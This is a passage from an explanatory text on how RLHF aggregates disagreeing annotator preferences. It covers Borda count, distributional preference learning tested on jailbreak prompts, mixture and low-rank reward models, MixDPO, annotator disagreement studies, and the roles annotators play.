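the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any set of scores, and equal numbers of comparisons for all pairs.

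Borda count also equals a response's average percentile in people's personal rankings, so it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Once a response is at the top of someone's ranking, liking it even more can't raise its percentile.

Suppose the dataset also contains four poor responses, and the majority ranks A first, B second and the poor ones last. The result then depends on where the minority puts A. (The table leaves out comparisons of a response with itself, which don't affect the order.)

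| Ranking given by the 20% | Borda count of A | Borda count of B |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A, then the poor responses | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| B, then the poor responses, then A | 0.80 | 0.84 |

With the lower ranking, B gets the higher reward even though 80% of people prefer A. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. The votes look the same whether the minority really finds A worse than the poor responses or is only pretending to.

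*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Borda count tends to favour compromises that no group strongly objects to over responses that divide people. Here B is the compromise, since nobody ranks it below second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can dilute what a large group strongly wants and can also erase rare but important preferences.

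### An experiment with mixed instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on both the helpful and harmless subsets isn't given the instructions that annotators had for each pair.

The researchers gave each reward model a safe response and a harmful response to each jailbreak prompt, a request worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. Their "jailbreak rate" is the percentage of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. It doesn't measure how often a chatbot would comply.

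They also tested a new method, distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a range of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Contradictory votes on similar responses push $s$ up. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

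A developer can then rank responses cautiously, by a low percentile instead of the mean. With a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is about $\mu - 2.33s$. If a harmful response has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, its 1st percentile is −0.83. A safe response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a 1st percentile of 0.30, so it ranks higher.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
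|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on both subsets still preferred a quarter of the harmful responses, probably because they did more of what the user asked. Both DPL models, which predict a range of scores for each response, had higher jailbreak rates than the ordinary model until the researchers switched to using the 1st percentile of that range.

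DPL detected the mixture without labels showing which subset each pair came from. In the version with a mean and a deviation, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpful subset and 77% for the harmless one, but only 53% for the two combined.

Caution doesn't always protect a minority. Suppose leaving out the grant has a utility of zero for everyone, and mentioning it is worth −1 to the majority and +10 to the minority. The 1st percentile for mentioning it is −1, so a cautious developer leaves it out. If instead mentioning it has a utility of zero, leaving it out is worth +1 to the majority and −10 to the minority. The 1st percentile for leaving it out is now −10, so the same developer mentions it. Both versions produce identical votes, so the developer can't tell from the data which one is right.

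### When one vote per person is not enough

When people split evenly between two responses, they may form two camps with stable and opposite preferences, they may all be choosing at random, or they may all consider the responses equally good and resent having to pick. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a single anonymous vote from each person can't distinguish these cases, however many people vote. Each case calls for a different remedy. The developer might personalize for the two camps, average out the random choices, or ask a better question of people who resent having to pick.

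Asking the same person twice separates stable camps from noise. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the probability that votes from two different people disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the probability that two votes from one person do, then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between people's average votes (with a vote for A counted as +1 and a vote for B as −1). In the 80/20 example, two different people disagree 32% of the time. Members of stable camps never contradict themselves, so the gap is 32 points. If everyone instead had an 80% chance of choosing A on each occasion, people would contradict themselves 32% of the time too, and the gap would be zero.

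An option to express no preference reveals ties, which repeating a question does not. A developer could add both the option and repeated questions to a small part of the dataset, though each estimate applies to only one question and needs many repeats.

A stable preference may not be worth serving. For example, an annotator may reliably pick the longer answer out of habit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect no underlying preference, and that researchers should establish how much a response means before asking how to combine it with others.

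### Finding groups with and without identities

Groups are much easier to find when the data identifies each annotator, because one person's choices on different prompts form a pattern. The PRISM dataset does this. *PEBS* (2026) uses 26,876 preference pairs from PRISM, made by 1,391 people, or about 19 pairs each.

A mixture model assumes that each annotator belongs to one of several groups, each with its own reward function $r_k$ and share $\pi_k$. The probability of all the choices made by annotator $n$ is

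$$P(\text{choices of } n) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_k(x_i, y_{r,i})\big).$$

Fitting the model estimates each group's size and reward, and which group each person probably belongs to. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and people in the first make a particular choice with 70% probability, compared with 30% in the second. If someone makes one such choice, the odds that they belong to the first group are only 2.3 to 1, but after five such choices the odds are 69 to 1.

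People don't always fit neatly into groups. Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), which Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses as a building block, describes each person by a mixture of shared reward functions $v_1, \dots, v_K$:

$$R_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\, v_k(x,y).$$

Training fits the shared functions and everyone's weights together. Adding a new person then requires estimating only $K$ more numbers, and Freedman cites evidence that about ten comparisons are enough. The shared functions may not correspond to recognizable preferences, such as a taste for short answers.

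Freedman lets a jury of these personal reward models rank several candidate responses and vote on them. This makes the method of aggregation explicit, so a developer can inspect it or change who sits on the jury. The main version uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. Adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the outcome. In the example with six responses, this method would choose A whichever of the two rankings the minority submitted, because 80% of voters put A first. It would therefore prevent the minority from winning by misreporting, but it wouldn't help students who need the grant. Freedman has tested the approach only with simulated annotators.

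Without identities, a developer can still allow preferences to vary in strength. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace DPO's fixed constant $\beta$ with a distribution $p(\beta)$ learned during training:

$$L_{\text{Mix}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the usual difference between the two log-probability ratios, before it is multiplied by $\beta$. A wide distribution suggests that the dataset mixes strong and weak preferences.

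This method can't find a group that wants the opposite of the majority, because $\beta$ is always positive. The formula also implies that the more badly the model gets a pair wrong, the less that pair influences training, whereas in ordinary DPO such pairs keep nearly their full influence. Reducing their influence helps if the pairs are mislabeled, but it could also reduce the influence of a minority whose choices contradict everyone else's.

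### Groups hidden by averages

Imai and colleagues found that averages can hide large differences between groups. They trained a small Llama model with DPO on PRISM and Community Alignment and compared annotators with different levels of education. They measured the preference margin, which is how much more probability the model gives to the response a person chose than to the one they rejected. Groups with few annotators tended to have below-average margins.

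The usual average margin weights every comparison equally. If a group with 900 comparisons has an average margin of 1 and a group with 100 has an average margin of 0.2, the overall average is 0.92. Weighting the groups equally gives 0.6, which makes the smaller group's low margin easier to notice.

On PRISM, MixDPO raised the average margin across groups for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while the average across comparisons stayed about the same. The evidence for any one small group is limited, because each test used 425 examples and a group with 2% of them would have about nine. A larger margin also doesn't mean the model ranks more pairs correctly.

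A reward model for a minority can also overemphasize how that minority differs from everyone else. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tests country-specific models on all of a country's PRISM pairs and separately on those that contradict a global model. If a model does well only on the contradictory pairs, it may have learned the country's most unusual opinions and lost the preferences its people share with others.

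Similar problems arise when annotators label texts instead of comparing responses. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on about half of the posts. In 405 of the 950 disagreements in the test set (42.6%), all three considered the post harmful but disagreed about whether it was hateful or offensive.

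Classifiers trained on the majority label were right about 80% of the time when annotators agreed and 58% when they didn't. Training on the proportions of votes made no significant difference. A model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators did slightly worse on disputed posts, at 54.5%, but was less confident in its errors. It averaged the outputs to make its final prediction, which may have removed the minority views it had learned. The test also seems to use majority labels as the correct answers, in which case predicting the minority label counts as an error.

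Three annotators are too few to show what the disagreements mean. In a two-to-one split, the third person may hold a different view or may have misread the post. If 20% of people hold a minority view on a post, three randomly selected annotators will include none of them 51% of the time, so about half of such posts would look unanimous. The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about a boundary post, more than half of the highlighted words were the same, so careless reading is a less likely explanation, at least for those pairs.

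Sometimes people agree that several responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses, with three people judging every prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two responses, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most of the judges accepted. This doesn't show distinct cultural groups, because the participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses independently and at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more approved responses.

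### Do models absorb the annotators' other traits?

A model trained on a group's choices could in principle learn more than the preference those choices express. Researchers tested this by training four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on neutral PRISM conversations. Each copy was trained on about 600 pairs from one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. They then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

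No model showed a reliable sign of having picked up its annotators' national opinions. The US and UK models matched their own countries slightly better than the others, the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, and all four differences were compatible with zero. The US and UK models differed slightly in style, such as in the number of colons, but only three of 22 measures differed reliably. A classifier correctly identified which of these two models had written a text 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing the US model. The model and datasets were very small, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

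### Several orderings inside one model

A language model's choices can also look like the votes of a divided group. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items. In one task, based on the Moral Machine experiment, the models had to decide whom a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

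Several consistent rankings can combine to produce a strong cycle, which a single ranking with independent random errors can't. If one third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Cycles can therefore reveal groups even in anonymous data, if people compare the same items in many combinations. Ordinary preference data rarely allows this, because most responses appear in only one pair.

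Chawla and colleagues fitted the choices with a mixture of rankings:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right],$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a coin-toss choice. In most cases, the mixture predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and on a task about radioactive half-lives.

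Multiple rankings don't always reflect multiple values, since some models also had several rankings of US cities by population, a question with a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its largest ranking. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like separate rankings.

The same method, applied to human answers from the Moral Machine, produced a largest ranking that accounted for 59% of comparisons and favoured saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% fitted neither description. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the largest human one. Training on pooled preferences might have removed the minority rankings, but the study didn't test this.

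If an AI judge alternates between rankings, its labels could contain several latent groups with no annotator identities to separate them.

### What annotators are for

Whether a developer should keep a minority's preferences depends partly on why the developer collected human annotations. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

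When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, it treated annotators as an extension of its researchers. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred to hire annotators who agreed with them. On this view, the designers can overrule anyone. If a group prefers unsafe answers, the designers can delete or swap its labels without further argument. They can do the same to low-income students, whose votes give the designers no independent reason to have the model mention the grant.

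If a developer treats annotators' votes as evidence, it matters what they are evidence of. Someone with relevant knowledge can be right when the majority is wrong, and low-income students probably know best how missing a grant affects them. A vote for an unsafe answer on Chatbot Arena mainly shows that the visitor wanted it, and is weak evidence of whether it would harm anyone. Votes can also be evidence of what a community thinks, and a developer should then record the split instead of keeping only the majority's view. But knowing that 20% of people want an answer isn't enough to decide whether a model should give it.

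Annotators with authority resemble a small legislature, whose decisions count because its members represent the people affected, so Coyne thinks they should be a random or representative sample. This gives a minority a claim to be heard even when it can't show that it is right, and it may justify giving the group extra weight. If a representative group deliberately decided that a model should answer certain dangerous requests, the developer couldn't dismiss the decision as a labelling error, though Coyne doesn't think such authority has to be unlimited. Arena's voters have no comparable claim, because they selected themselves and only chose between two answers.

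Coyne warns against combining these roles carelessly. A developer might recruit a diverse group to represent the public and then remove the people who disagree with the designers, so that the group no longer represents the public. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers could decide on tone, knowledgeable annotators could check medical facts, and a representative group could decide how a model handles political controversies. It is still an open question how to weigh the results against one another.

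### Personalization and its limits

Another option is to personalize, as Movva and colleagues did with paragraphs and lists, instead of looking for one answer. Gârbacea (2026) argues for doing this much more widely in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*.

The case for a shared standard is that people know what to expect from a model, and outsiders can audit it and hold its developer responsible. Personalization risks creating echo chambers. It also requires detailed profiles, which can expose private information or help a system manipulate people.

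Gârbacea proposes personalizing within limits. Style, format and technical level could adapt freely, while sensitive and value-laden topics would need safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to others would be the same for everyone. A model could write in paragraphs for people who like them, but it wouldn't give answers that endanger others to people who prefer unsafe answers. The students might not need personalization, since the chatbot could ask about their finances or mention the grant to everyone, which would barely inconvenience the majority.

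Someone still has to set the limits, and people disagree about which requests are dangerous. Gârbacea proposes public deliberation and a right to challenge the rules. If that process ends in a vote, the result can depend on the voting rule. In the earlier example, when the minority ranks A last, B wins under Borda count but A wins under instant-runoff voting.
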